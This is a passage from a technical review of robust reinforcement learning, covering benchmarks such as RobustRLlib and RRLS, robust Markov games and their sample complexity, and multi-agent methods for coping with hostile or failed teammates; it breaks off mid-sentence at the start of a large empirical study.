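*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different estimate of regret, called maximised negative advantage. Maximum Monte Carlo can show that a high return is possible in a scenario only after at least one good run, which the agent may never achieve in the hardest scenarios. Maximised negative advantage can use a promising moment partway through a failed run. Suppose a robot expects a return of 0.3 at the start, then reaches a junction from which it expects 0.8 in total. If both expectations are accurate and the environment is deterministic, a return of 0.8 was achievable from the start, so the regret is at least 0.5.

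Mead and colleagues also changed how the adversary builds scenarios. In a large maze, random generation seldom produces the rare layouts that require a new skill, such as finding a key for a locked door that blocks the only route. A network that designs the whole maze beforehand receives a single score at the end, with no indication of which walls mattered. They therefore generate each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, and score the generator as the agent moves. The combined method consistently beat earlier methods, by the widest margin in large mazes.

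The new estimate depends on a value network, which may predict success in a maze that has no solution. Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved, so that unsolvable mazes don't fill the training set. This also discards solvable mazes the agent has not yet solved, including those that would reveal that it consistently pursues the wrong goal.

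## Which single-agent methods hold up when all face the same tests?

Researchers usually test a robust method against the kind of disturbance it targets, in an environment they chose. Gu and colleagues criticised this in 2025 because it makes published scores hard to compare. *RobustRLlib*, released in October 2026, runs many methods through the same tests. None of the six earlier benchmarks it lists covered more than four robust algorithms.

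### The tests and the score

The main comparison covers 14 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. Eight of the 20 learn online, by acting in a simulator, and the other 12 learn offline, from recordings. The tasks include running and hopping robots, a robot arm and hand, mazes, a racing car and a lunar lander.

The researchers trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds, froze the policies, and ran each one for 20 episodes in every disturbed setting. The online methods have 110 settings and the offline methods have another 110. Most of these multiply one physical quantity, such as gravity or motor strength, by a fixed factor. For the walking robots, the factor is 0.9 or 1.1 at the mildest of four levels and 0.6 or 1.4 at the strongest. Another 44 settings apply one source of disturbance at a time, such as noise or delay, and nine more, including combinations, bring the total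 to 273.

The score puts all tasks on one scale:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$\bar R$ is the policy's average return, and the two reference returns are the same for every method. For the one-legged hopper, they are about −20 for random actions and 3,234 for an expert policy, so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

The overall score averages a method's results over the settings and then over the tasks, with no special weight for the lowest result. This is close to the objective that domain randomisation maximises, which is expected return over a range of disturbances. A method trained for the worst case could perform well in the worst case and still rank below other methods on this score.

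### How much of the lead comes from robust training

The robust methods scored an average of 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest disturbance level, but only 5.1 points more at the strongest. Both groups got worse as the disturbances grew, and the robust group's scores fell further. If the robust methods' lead came mainly from resisting disturbances, it should have grown, or at least held steady.

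Part of a robust method's performance comes from the learning algorithm it builds on. *RobustRLlib* therefore also compares robust methods with their own base algorithms, where it includes them. It groups the robust methods by the part of training they change.

| What the methods change | Methods with a matching base | Gain over own base | Group's gain over all six standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
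| Online: the environment | DR-SAC, RARL-PPO | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Online: the learning rule or its inputs | ATLA-PPO, ATLA-SA-PPO, RSC-SAC | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Offline: the learning rule | ATLA-IQL | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Offline: the data | RSC-IQL | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline: generated futures | ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | +2.5 | +9.8 |

The last part of a hyphenated name is usually the base algorithm, and DR stands for domain randomisation. In the bottom row, the lead is almost 10 points, but it is only 2.5 points over IQL, the algorithm that all three methods build on. The 95 per cent interval for the 2.5-point gain runs from −0.3 to 4.9, so the true gain may be zero. The intervals for both online groups are well above zero.

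### Sorting the methods by objective

These groups mix objectives. The top row averages domain randomisation with RARL, so its gain of 6.6 points can't show which objective works better.

Eight of the 14 robust methods optimise for some kind of worst case. Two versions of RARL and three of ATLA train an adversary. RFQI uses robust backups with a total-variation uncertainty set. RAMBO and ROMB learn a model of the environment from recorded data, then adjust the model so that the policy does badly in it, while keeping the model consistent with the data.

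Four methods keep an average objective: DR-SAC; FWM, which learns from generated futures; and the two versions of RSC, which alters recorded experience so that the agent can't rely on coincidences in it. The other two methods fall between average and worst-case objectives. RORL smooths the policy and lowers uncertain value estimates. PLR-PVL chooses among imagined futures by positive value loss, one of the regret estimates used in the maze experiments.

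The single-source tests come closest to comparing average and worst-case objectives directly. They cover four kinds of disturbance, and nearly all use the hopper. DR-SAC, which optimises an average objective, did best when the dynamics changed and when actions took effect late. ATLA-SA-PPO, a worst-case method that adds a memory and a penalty for changing actions to ATLA, did best when observations were disturbed and when actions were disturbed.

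The type of disturbance a method was designed for was a poor guide to its performance in these tests. RARL was designed for changed dynamics but did not perform best on them. DR-SAC had trained without delays, and ATLA-SA-PPO had trained against an adversary that only falsified observations. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also found that robustness transferred to disturbances absent from training, in this case in a small language model trained to use software tools. Training with randomised disturbances recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy the model lost to runtime errors, although that training included no such errors. *AgentRobustBench* attributes this to the model having learned to keep retrying.

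The adversary may explain only part of the two leaders' success. In 106 of the 110 online settings of the main comparison, the quantity that changes also varied during DR-SAC's training, though usually by no more than 10 per cent. Motor strength, which accounts for three of the five changes in dynamics in the single-source tests, also varied during that training. SAC-type algorithms generally did better than PPO-type ones on the walking robots in any case. ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about 5 million steps, against 2 million for ordinary PPO and 1 million for DR-SAC, and it could use the last 100 steps to infer sensor errors.

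The result for domain randomisation also depends on how widely the parameters are varied. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that a narrow range often improved on training without randomisation, while wider ranges could cancel the gain. The best range varied with the task and the algorithm. DR-SAC's range of 10 per cent is narrow, and a wider one might have improved or worsened the result.

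### Several disturbances at once

*RobustRLlib* tested only its strongest online and offline methods, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, under combined disturbances. The hopper's test combined altered friction, mass and motor strength with noisy motors, occasional pushes of 119 newtons, and a delay of 8 or 16 milliseconds before each action took effect. A robot arm that pushes an object faced even larger changes, with the mass of its parts ranging from 3 per cent to 32 times the normal value.

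Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Delay alone lowered the hopper's score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. Moving the arm's goal by 25 centimetres lowered its score by about a quarter. DR-SAC wasn't in this test, although it had the best record on dynamics and delay, the two disturbances that lowered the hopper's score the most.

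### What robustness costs when nothing goes wrong

*RobustRLlib* plots scores without disturbance but doesn't list their values, so it doesn't quantify how much performance each method lost in exchange for robustness. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a case where this loss was small. Its robust method did slightly worse than PolyGRAD, which has no robust training, in the nominal environment but better once the physics changed.

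An older benchmark, *RRLS* (the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), is more informative about the trade-off between average and worst-case performance. It compared five methods, all built on the TD3 algorithm. Each was trained for 5 million steps with ten seeds, then tested on an evenly spaced grid of three physical parameters per robot. The ranges were much wider than in *RobustRLlib*. For example, the half-cheetah's friction ran from a quarter of its normal value to ten times normal. Each table cell gives the lowest return on the grid, then the average.

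| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, no robust training | −124 / 2,600 | −546 / 2,351 | 69 / 733 | 114 / 2,965 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 / 7,501 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 245 / 1,688 | 1,318 / 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 2,032 / 4,001 | 274 / 1,193 | 2,214 / 4,311 |
| RARL | 960 / 4,651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 360 / 2,493 |

Domain randomisation had the highest average score on every robot. M2TD3, whose adversary changes the physical parameters, had the highest worst-case score on all but the half-cheetah. The difference was clearest on the ant, where domain randomisation scored about a third more than M2TD3 on average but almost nothing in its worst environment.

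M2TD3 also beat plain TD3 on both measures on all four robots, so here worst-case training improved average performance across changed environments. *RobustRLlib* doesn't include M2TD3, the strongest worst-case method in the 2024 tests, so DR-SAC's lead on dynamics doesn't reflect a comparison with it.

RARL did worse on average than plain TD3 on three of the four robots. This may be because its adversary pushes the robot, whereas these tests changed mass and friction. The training may also have gone badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* plotted 50,000 moments from RARL training of a simulated walker and found that the walker was often slumped and barely moving.

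Some of these differences are uncertain. On the walker, M2TD3's lowest return had a standard deviation of 1,330 across seeds, which is larger than its lead over domain randomisation. On a fifth robot, a humanoid learning to stand, the results varied too much to rank the methods.

High returns can also hide problems that the reward doesn't measure. In another *RobustRLlib* test, a robot arm had to open a drawer without straining its joints. Domain randomisation with PPO succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes but exceeded the joint-strain limit in all of them. SPiDR, which combines domain randomisation with a constraint on that strain, was equally successful and stayed within the limit 84 per cent of the time.

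### Defences that do more harm than the attack

Designers can also leave the policy as it is and filter its observations. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) compared such filters on a lunar lander and a simulated motorway. They combined six trained agents with four attack conditions (including no attack) and eight defence conditions (including no defence), giving 192 settings. They ran each setting for 600 episodes, spread over five attack strengths from zero upwards.

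The score is the agent's return averaged over the attack strengths, divided by its return without attacks or defences, so a score of 1 means no average loss of return. DQN and SAC are two standard learning algorithms. The single-step attack follows the policy's gradient once to find a damaging false observation, and the ten-step attack follows it ten times.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Moving average | Coarse rounding | Clipping outliers | Attack detector |
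|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN lander, single-step | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| SAC lander, ten-step | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| SAC driver, ten-step | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

The detector replaces any suspicious observation with the last one it accepted. The DQN lander scored about −2.02 with this detector under every attack, so the detector must cause most of the damage. A falling lander's readings change quickly, and the detector may be flagging ordinary changes as attacks, which would leave the policy to act on old data.

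Mohan and colleagues describe the moving average over the last three observations as consistently strong. It was the best defence for the SAC lander, but it nearly halved the score of the SAC driver, which the attack hadn't harmed. These agents had trained without any filter, and an agent trained with the moving average might have learned to allow for its lag.

Two of the six agents are of little use for judging robustness. Mohan and colleagues point out that the PPO lander was so poor to begin with that attacks often raised its score. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, which suggests that its actions hardly depended on what it observed.

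### What a fixed grid can't find

The lowest score on a grid is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, as is the lowest score against a trained adversary. Suppose the delivery robot starts to sway when its load is between 11.2 and 11.6 kilograms. Tests at 10, 11, 12 and 13 kilograms would miss the problem. Smaller steps would find it, but the number of tests grows quickly as more quantities vary.

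The main *RobustRLlib* grid changes one quantity at a time. For each walking robot, it tests eight altered values each of gravity, build and motor strength. With the normal values included, those three quantities have 729 combinations, and the grid contains 25 of them. A robot that copes with strong gravity and weak motors separately may still collapse when it faces both, and the grid doesn't test for this.

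Fixed tests also don't time disturbances for when the agent is most vulnerable. In the single-source tests, the hopper gets a 60-newton push in a random direction every 250 steps, whatever it is doing. An adversary with the same force could wait until the hopper was landing badly. The observation attack in those tests looks for the false reading that most changes the policy's next action, which may not be the one that most lowers its return. According to the benchmark's description, this attack also requires a policy network without memory. ATLA-SA-PPO, which led on observations, has a memory, so it is unclear how hard its test was.

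Testing every policy against trained attackers doesn't fully solve this. Andam and colleagues found that the training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one algorithm often produced a weak one against another. The same set of attackers can therefore be much weaker against some policies than others. Earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200 attackers per policy, and a policy could do well simply because none of them happened to be effective against it.

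## What does the worst case mean when several agents act?

When a delivery robot works among other robots, its performance depends on what they do. Its worst case could be a hostile environment, a hostile opponent, or a teammate that has broken down or been hacked. An assumption that protects it from an opponent can stop it from cooperating with a teammate.

### Opponents and teammates

Suppose a thief waits for the robot in one of two alleys. If the robot takes the other alley, it always delivers its parcel. If it meets the thief in the wide left alley, it gets past with probability 0.4. If it meets the thief in the right alley, it never gets past. This is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The robot's max-min policy is to take the left alley with probability 0.625, which gives it a 0.625 chance of delivering wherever the thief waits. The thief can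 keep that chance from going any higher by waiting in the left alley with probability 0.625.

So no policy does better against a competent thief than the max-min one. The two figures are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions, which is why max-min play suits such games. Another policy can do better against a weak opponent. For example, if the thief always waited on the right, the robot could always go left and never lose a parcel.

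Most other agents, unlike a thief, don't set out to harm the robot. A rival firm's robot is designed to deliver its own parcels and has no reason to give up deliveries just to obstruct another robot. The max-min rule nevertheless assumes that a rival will do whatever harms the robot most, and that several rivals will work together to do so.

The max-min rule can leave teammates with less than they would earn by cooperating. Suppose two robots each earn 5 if they carry a refrigerator together. A robot that tries to lift it alone strains its motors and scores −5. A robot that carries small parcels instead earns 2 whatever the other does. The worst case is −5 for lifting and 2 for carrying parcels, so a max-min robot carries parcels. If both robots reason this way, each earns 2 when it could have earned 5.

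If the partner fails to lift with probability $q$, lifting earns $5-10q$ on average, which is more than 2 when $q$ is below 0.3. Using the max-min rule amounts to assuming that $q$ is 1. Methods for training robust teams therefore need some limit on how badly a teammate can behave.

### Robust Markov games

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several players. All of them act at each step, the next state depends on the joint action (the full list of what each player did), and each player has its own reward. *Robust Markov games* add uncertainty about the environment. Kardeş and coauthors studied an early version in 2011, and *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020) brought the idea into multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each player $i$ has its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}_i$ and judges a joint policy $\pi$ by its own worst-case return:

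$$J_i^{\text{rob}}(\pi)=\min_{m\in\mathcal{U}_i}J_i(\pi,m)$$

Each player may plan for a different worst-case environment. Suppose two robots race for a single parcel, and each wins half the time in the nominal environment. If each allows for a 0.1 shift in probability against itself, each estimates its own chance of winning at 0.4. The two chances add up to 0.8 instead of 1, so the game they are planning for is no longer zero-sum, even though the race itself still is. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is the usual result of making a zero-sum game robust. This matters because two-player zero-sum games are the main class in which a Nash equilibrium is easy to compute.

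A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A small change in the environment can completely alter the equilibrium. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues illustrate this with a game between a fisherman and an officer who tries to prevent illegal fishing. The fisherman loses his licence after 100 punishments. The game is set in two cities that differ only in one parameter, which is 0.049 in one and 0.051 in the other. In the ordinary game, the fisherman is never punished under one city's equilibrium and loses his licence under the other's. The robust version of the game has the same equilibrium in both cities.

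Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, and learning one can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players. Researchers therefore often aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium. Picture a dispatcher that draws a joint action at random at each step and privately tells each robot its part. The dispatcher's plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no robot would do better by ignoring its instructions altogether while the others kept following theirs. In a *robust* coarse correlated equilibrium, each robot makes this comparison using its own worst-case return. An approximate version allows a gain of at most $\varepsilon$:

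$$\max_{\pi_i'}J_i^{\text{rob}}(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J_i^{\text{rob}}(\pi)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every player } i$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is what the other players do when they follow the plan, and $\pi_i'$ is any policy that ignores the plan. The condition must hold from every starting state.

An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. If both robots leave the refrigerator where it is, neither gains by trying to lift it alone, so doing nothing is also an equilibrium. The definition also assumes that the other players follow the plan, so it protects against an unexpected environment but not, by itself, against a teammate that stops cooperating.

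### Millions of joint actions

If each agent has five actions, every extra agent multiplies the number of joint actions by five. Two agents have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125 and ten have 9,765,625. Each joint action can lead to different next states, so a learner that estimates transition probabilities for all of them needs an enormous amount of data. Researchers call this the curse of multiagency.

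The method of Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues does estimate them all. It samples every joint action equally often in every state at every time step. Then it works backwards from the last step, performing a robust backup for each player and solving for an equilibrium in each state. With total-variation uncertainty sets and rewards between 0 and 1, it needs about

$$\frac{SH^3D\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad D=\min\Bigl\{H,\frac{1}{\min_i\sigma_i}\Bigr\}$$

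samples from a generative model. $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, $A_i$ the number of actions of player $i$ and $\sigma_i$ that player's radius. The symbol $\prod_i A_i$ means all the $A_i$ multiplied together, which is the number of joint actions. As with a single agent, a larger total-variation radius reduces the number of samples needed, but here the player with the smallest radius determines the saving for everyone.

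They also proved a lower bound for this kind of sampling. It has the same form, except that the largest single $A_i$ replaces the product. For ten agents with five actions each, the two bounds differ by a factor of 1,953,125, so for two years it was unclear whether robust learning requires trying every joint action.

By 2023, algorithms for ordinary Markov games could learn a coarse correlated equilibrium with a number of samples that grows with the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product. For ten players with five actions each, that sum is 50. Each player tracks how well its own actions do, averaged over the other players' choices.

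### Why averaging over the other players fails

Wang gives a small example of why this doesn't carry over to the robust game. There are two possible next states, worth 0 and 1, and the total-variation radius is 1/2. Another player tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions. One always leads to the state worth 0 and the other to the state worth 1.

After the first action, the adversary can do no further harm, so the robust value is 0. After the second, it can move half the probability to the bad state, so the robust value is 1/2. The average of the two robust values is 1/4.

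Now suppose a learner ignores the other player's action and records only the state it reaches. It sees each state half the time. From these pooled probabilities, the adversary can move the good state's entire probability of 1/2 to the bad state, so the robust value is 0. Averaging after the worst-case calculation, instead of before it, gives 1/4.

The two answers differ because pooling lets the adversary use its full allowance where it can do harm. When each joint action has a separate allowance, the half available after the first action is useless, since the outcome is already bad.

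Ordinary algorithms also learn from one observed next state at a time, which causes a similar error. Suppose a joint action leads to each of two states with probability 1/2, so its robust value is 0. A learner that treats a single sample as the whole distribution calculates 0 half the time and 1/2 the rest, or 1/4 on average. More single samples won't correct this, because each has the same bias. Wang proves that no other way of scoring a single next state avoids this bias for all transition probabilities.

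### Changing the uncertainty set

Before Wang's result, the way round this was to change the uncertainty set. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, averaged the nominal transitions over the other players' actions and put a total-variation ball around the average. Each player then has one uncertainty set for each state and each of its own actions, but the set depends on the other players' policies. They call these sets fictitious, and they took the idea from behavioural economics, where studies suggest that people respond to the overall uncertainty about what others will do. With these sets, about

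$$\frac{SH^6D\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples are enough. This was the first bound for robust Markov games to grow with the sum of the players' actions instead of the product.

In the coin example, the fictitious set gives a value of 0 by definition, so the pooled calculation is now correct, but the player is preparing for a different worst case. With the same radius and the same values for the next states, a fictitious set cannot give a higher value, so avoiding the product may also make the policy more cautious.

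Jiao and Li instead model an adversary that sends the game to the worst state with a fixed probability $\theta$ and otherwise leaves the nominal transitions alone. If $\theta$ is 1/2 in the coin example, both ways of averaging give 1/4. Their bound has only $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator, but their adversary can't choose which outcomes to make less likely.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) extends the fictitious sets to problems with too many states for a table. The method assumes that a known list of $d$ features for each player's state and action predicts the average transitions and rewards. It needs about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, however many states there are. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, so $H^9$ alone is a billion for ten-step episodes.

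### Wang's bound and its price

In November 2026, Wang proved that the original uncertainty sets don't require the product either. The method works backwards through the episode like this:

1. Take a state at the current time step. The values of all later states are already known approximately.
2. Let each player draw an action from its current mixture of actions.
3. Sample the next state many times, but only for the joint action that came up.
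4. Let each player calculate a robust backup from this batch, using its own radius and its own values, and adjust the probability of the action it played.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many rounds. The mixtures from all the rounds together become the dispatcher's plan for this state, and the average payoffs become its value for each player.

The batch in step 3 reduces the bias of single samples. With $n$ samples, the average error is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ times the gap between the best and worst next states, so with a batch of 100 it is at most 5 per cent of that gap. This limit doesn't depend on the number of states, and every player can use the same batch.

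The whole method needs about

$$\frac{SA_*H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples, where $A_*$ is the largest number of actions any one player has. The number of players enters only through a logarithm. In exchange, the bound grows much faster with the length of the episode, with $D$ and with the required accuracy. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by 16, compared with 4 in the bound of Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues.

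Wang's bound is smaller than theirs when

$$\frac{\prod_i A_i}{A_*}>\frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

If each agent has five actions, the left side is 625 for five agents and 1,953,125 for ten. The table gives the right side for several cases in which every agent has the same radius.

| Steps | Radius | $\varepsilon$ | Right side | Smaller bound, five agents | Smaller bound, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
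| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 200 | Wang | Wang |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 800 | Shi and colleagues | Wang |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100,000 | Shi and colleagues | Wang |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10,000,000 | Shi and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 10,000,000 | Shi and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |

In the second row, Wang's formula gives about 8 million samples per state for ten agents, while the older one gives 19.5 billion. For five agents, the older formula gives the smaller number. Each extra agent multiplies the left side by five, so even in the last two rows Wang's bound is smaller for twelve or more agents.

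These figures leave out logarithms and constant factors, and the constant in Wang's proof is 8,224, so they are not forecasts. Both results need a generative model. Wang's method finds only coarse correlated equilibria, whereas the older one can also find Nash equilibria. The lower bound suggests that the dependence on $A_*$ can't improve much, although Wang notes that the bound assumes samples are chosen in advance, while Wang's method chooses them as it goes. It is still unknown whether the high powers of $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ are necessary.

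### Small changes to everyone's actions

In a robust Markov game, once the players agree on a plan, each agent assumes the others will follow it. Other methods train agents for the possibility that the others deviate from the plan. These methods use neural networks, so the sample bounds above don't apply to them.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) builds on MADDPG, a standard algorithm for several agents with continuous actions. During training, each agent has a value network that takes every agent's observations and actions as input. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. Agents trained together adapt to each other's behaviour, and may do badly when an opponent changes how it acts.

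Their method, M3DDPG, trains each agent as if all the others were about to do whatever hurts it most. Finding those actions exactly is impractical, so M3DDPG takes the actions the others would normally choose and moves each a short way in the harmful direction:

$$a_j^\star=a_j-\alpha_j\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{a_j}Q_i$$

$Q_i$ is agent $i$'s value network, $a_j$ is another agent's action, and the gradient $g_j$ shows how changing that action would affect agent $i$'s return. The step size $\alpha_j$ determines how hostile agent $j$ can be. If it is zero, M3DDPG is ordinary MADDPG.

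Li, Wu and colleagues introduced the short step to save computation, but it also limits how cautious the trained agents become. A robot trained this way learns to handle a partner that lifts the refrigerator slightly off-centre, but not one that walks away. Although in principle only opponents' actions need to be changed, the researchers found that smaller changes to teammates' actions also helped.

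They tested the method in four simple games with moving dots, including a chase and a game in which two agents hide their target from a third. In every game, the highest score went to a team trained with M3DDPG facing an opponent trained with MADDPG, and the lowest went to a MADDPG team facing an M3DDPG opponent. They then froze the teams and trained a new opponent from scratch only to lower the team's reward. The M3DDPG teams did better than the MADDPG teams in all four games.

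The short step is also the main weakness, because it finds only the worst action near the usual one. An opponent with a completely different strategy can still beat the agent, as Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) instead looks for the worst way the other agents' policies could change, using a mathematical approximation of their networks to make the search manageable.

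### Few attacks from many attackers

*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers teams that share one reward, and limits the number of bad actions instead of their size. In its method, ROMANCE, an attacker can take over an agent for one step and force it to choose the action with the lowest estimated value, at most $K$ times in an episode. A team of five that acts for 100 steps takes 500 actions, so if $K$ is 8, at least 98.4 per cent of them are the team's own. Yuan and colleagues added the cap because an unlimited attacker could make the task impossible.

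The attacker has to decide which agents to attack and when, given the number of attacks it has left. During training, it tends to use all its attacks at the start, so the method rewards it for saving some for later.

To keep the team from overfitting to one attacker, ROMANCE uses a whole population and repeats these steps:

1. Select a group of attackers from an archive.
2. Train them to lower the team's reward and to choose different victims from one another in the same situations.
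3. Update the archive, favouring attackers that do a lot of damage and behave differently from the rest.
4. Train the team against the group.

The archive also preserves older kinds of attack, which helps to prevent the cycling that can occur in alternating training.

Yuan and colleagues tested ROMANCE in small battles from the video game StarCraft II, where a team of units has to defeat the computer's units. ROMANCE was at least as robust as the methods they compared it with, including when the number of attacks differed from the number in training. It is still a standard baseline, for example in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

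However, a cap on the total doesn't help a team prepare for several failures at once. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that attacks in training usually hit only one agent, which the others can easily learn to help. It proposes training teams against attacks that also hit the helpers.

### Working out who has failed

M3DDPG and ROMANCE prepare a team for bad actions without identifying which agent is responsible. But a robot whose partner has missed three meetings in a row should trust that partner less than one that has always arrived on time. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained agents to use such evidence. In a Byzantine failure, an agent may do anything, and the others don't know which agent has failed.

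In their model, chance decides at the start of each episode whether an agent has failed, and which one. A failed agent stays that way until the episode ends, and an adversary picks its actions. Every other agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possibility, and updates it from what it observes. It then chooses the policy with the highest value, averaged over these beliefs:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{\theta}b_t(\theta)\,\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(\pi,\hat\pi)$$

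Here $\theta$ denotes which agent has failed, $b_t(\theta)$ is the belief in $\theta$ at time $t$, and $V_\theta$ is the team's value when the failed agent follows the hostile policy $\hat\pi$. The minimum applies only to an agent that has failed, and it is weighted by the belief that the agent has failed.

In the refrigerator example, suppose 10 per cent of robots have failed and never lift. Working robots arrive on time in 90 per cent of cases and failed ones in 20 per cent. If the partner is on time, the chance that it has failed is about 2 per cent by Bayes' rule, so lifting is worthwhile. If it is late, the chance rises to 47 per cent, above the 30 per cent limit, and small parcels are the better choice. A robot that follows this rule earns 4.29 on average, compared with 4 for one that always lifts and 2 for one that assumes the worst.

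Li, Guo and colleagues proved that, given enough time, a policy based on updated beliefs does at least as well against the worst adversary as one based only on the starting probabilities. The proof relies on the beliefs eventually settling on the truth, so the guarantee doesn't cover short episodes. In practice, a neural network estimates the beliefs. During training it can learn from the simulator's record of which agents have failed, but afterwards it has to rely on observations.

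They tested the method in a small matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle of four units against three. In each test they froze the team's policies and trained an adversary to control one member.

- Against these adversaries, the method came close to the highest reward possible in all three games. It did about as well as a version that was told who had failed.
- Without an adversary, it did about as well as MAPPO, the ordinary algorithm it builds on, so this protection cost little in normal play.
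- Averaged over a wider range of problems, such as random teammates and false observations, its reward was about 6 per cent higher than that of the other methods in the first two games and 25 per cent higher in StarCraft.

The StarCraft battles also show how the other methods failed. When the hostile unit walked away from the fight, two units trained with M3DDPG followed it and left a third to face three enemies alone. A version of the Bayesian method without beliefs sometimes retreated at the right moment, but it spread its fire over two enemies instead of finishing one off. In one battle, two damaged units mistook the hostile unit's advance for help and fell back, which exposed a weaker teammate. The units with beliefs took turns shielding each other and attacked one enemy at a time.

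### Teammates that are only partly broken

This method represents beliefs about which agents have failed, but not how they failed. It assumes that a failed agent always acts as harmfully as possible, whereas a real robot with a worn motor may just be slow. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) argue that a team trained only against the worst adversary can do badly against a milder one, and may fall below its supposed minimum performance, because it has learned to recognise only one kind of behaviour.

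The BATPAL method grades a team member's failure by severity, which is the return the team loses as a fraction of the most that member could make it lose while the others carry on as usual. If the team earns 100 when everyone cooperates and a hostile member could cut that to 20, a fault that cuts it to 80 has a severity of 0.25, because the team loses 20 out of a possible 80. BATPAL divides the scale from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bands. It trains an adversary to do as much damage as it can within each band, and trains the team to adapt to its beliefs about who has failed and how badly.

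Kazari and Dán proved that if the team knows which member has failed and that the failure is in band $k$, the best worst-case policy for that band has a regret of at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$$

against any failure in the band. With four bands, the limit for the mildest failures in the example is 20. A single max-min policy has a limit of 80 for every failure, however mild. The proof assumes that the agents can observe the full state, and a team that has to infer the band from behaviour may do worse.

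Severe failures are probably easier to recognise, since Kazari found in earlier work that more damaging attacks tend to look more abnormal to teammates. BATPAL outperformed earlier robust methods on several benchmarks under a wide range of attacks, including kinds it hadn't been trained on. It still assumes that at most one team member has failed and that the failure doesn't change during the episode.

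## How well do multi-agent teams withstand noise, attacks and changed conditions?

Researchers often test robust teams, as they do single agents, against the kind of attack used in training. Broader tests give worse results. Ordinary teams often cope with mild noise, and better training helps, but a team that withstands one kind of attack can fail badly under another.

### A large test of ordinary teams

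Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments for *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using about 230,000 hours of graphics card time. Some of these researchers had also worked on the Bayesian method for dealing with failed teammates.

The study covers 18 tasks. In six, a pair of robot hands pushes, stacks or catches objects, and in another six, a swarm of small drones flies to its targets without colliding. Three involve traffic lights or lines of vehicles, and the last three involve keeping voltage steady in power networks with 6, 22 or 38 agents. The paper calls these environments "real-world" because they model real robots or use data from real networks, but the tests ran in simulation.

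The researchers trained the teams without disturbance, using MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, a method related to MAPPO for agents with different roles. They varied 15 training settings one at a time, which gave 34 configurations, and trained each with five random seeds. They then tested each team 27 times, once without disturbance and twice for each of 13 disturbances.

Of the thirteen disturbances, six affect observations, six affect actions and one changes the environment, for example the demand for electricity. Disturbances to observations and actions can be random, chosen to do the most harm at the current step, or produced by a trained attacker. Each of these three kinds is applied either to every agent with a budget of 0.1 or to a single agent with a budget of 0.2. For actions, the budget is the weight of the attacker's policy in a mixture with the agent's own.

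### During the disturbance and after it

Li and colleagues measure two things that earlier work often treated as one. Robustness is the return while the disturbance lasts:

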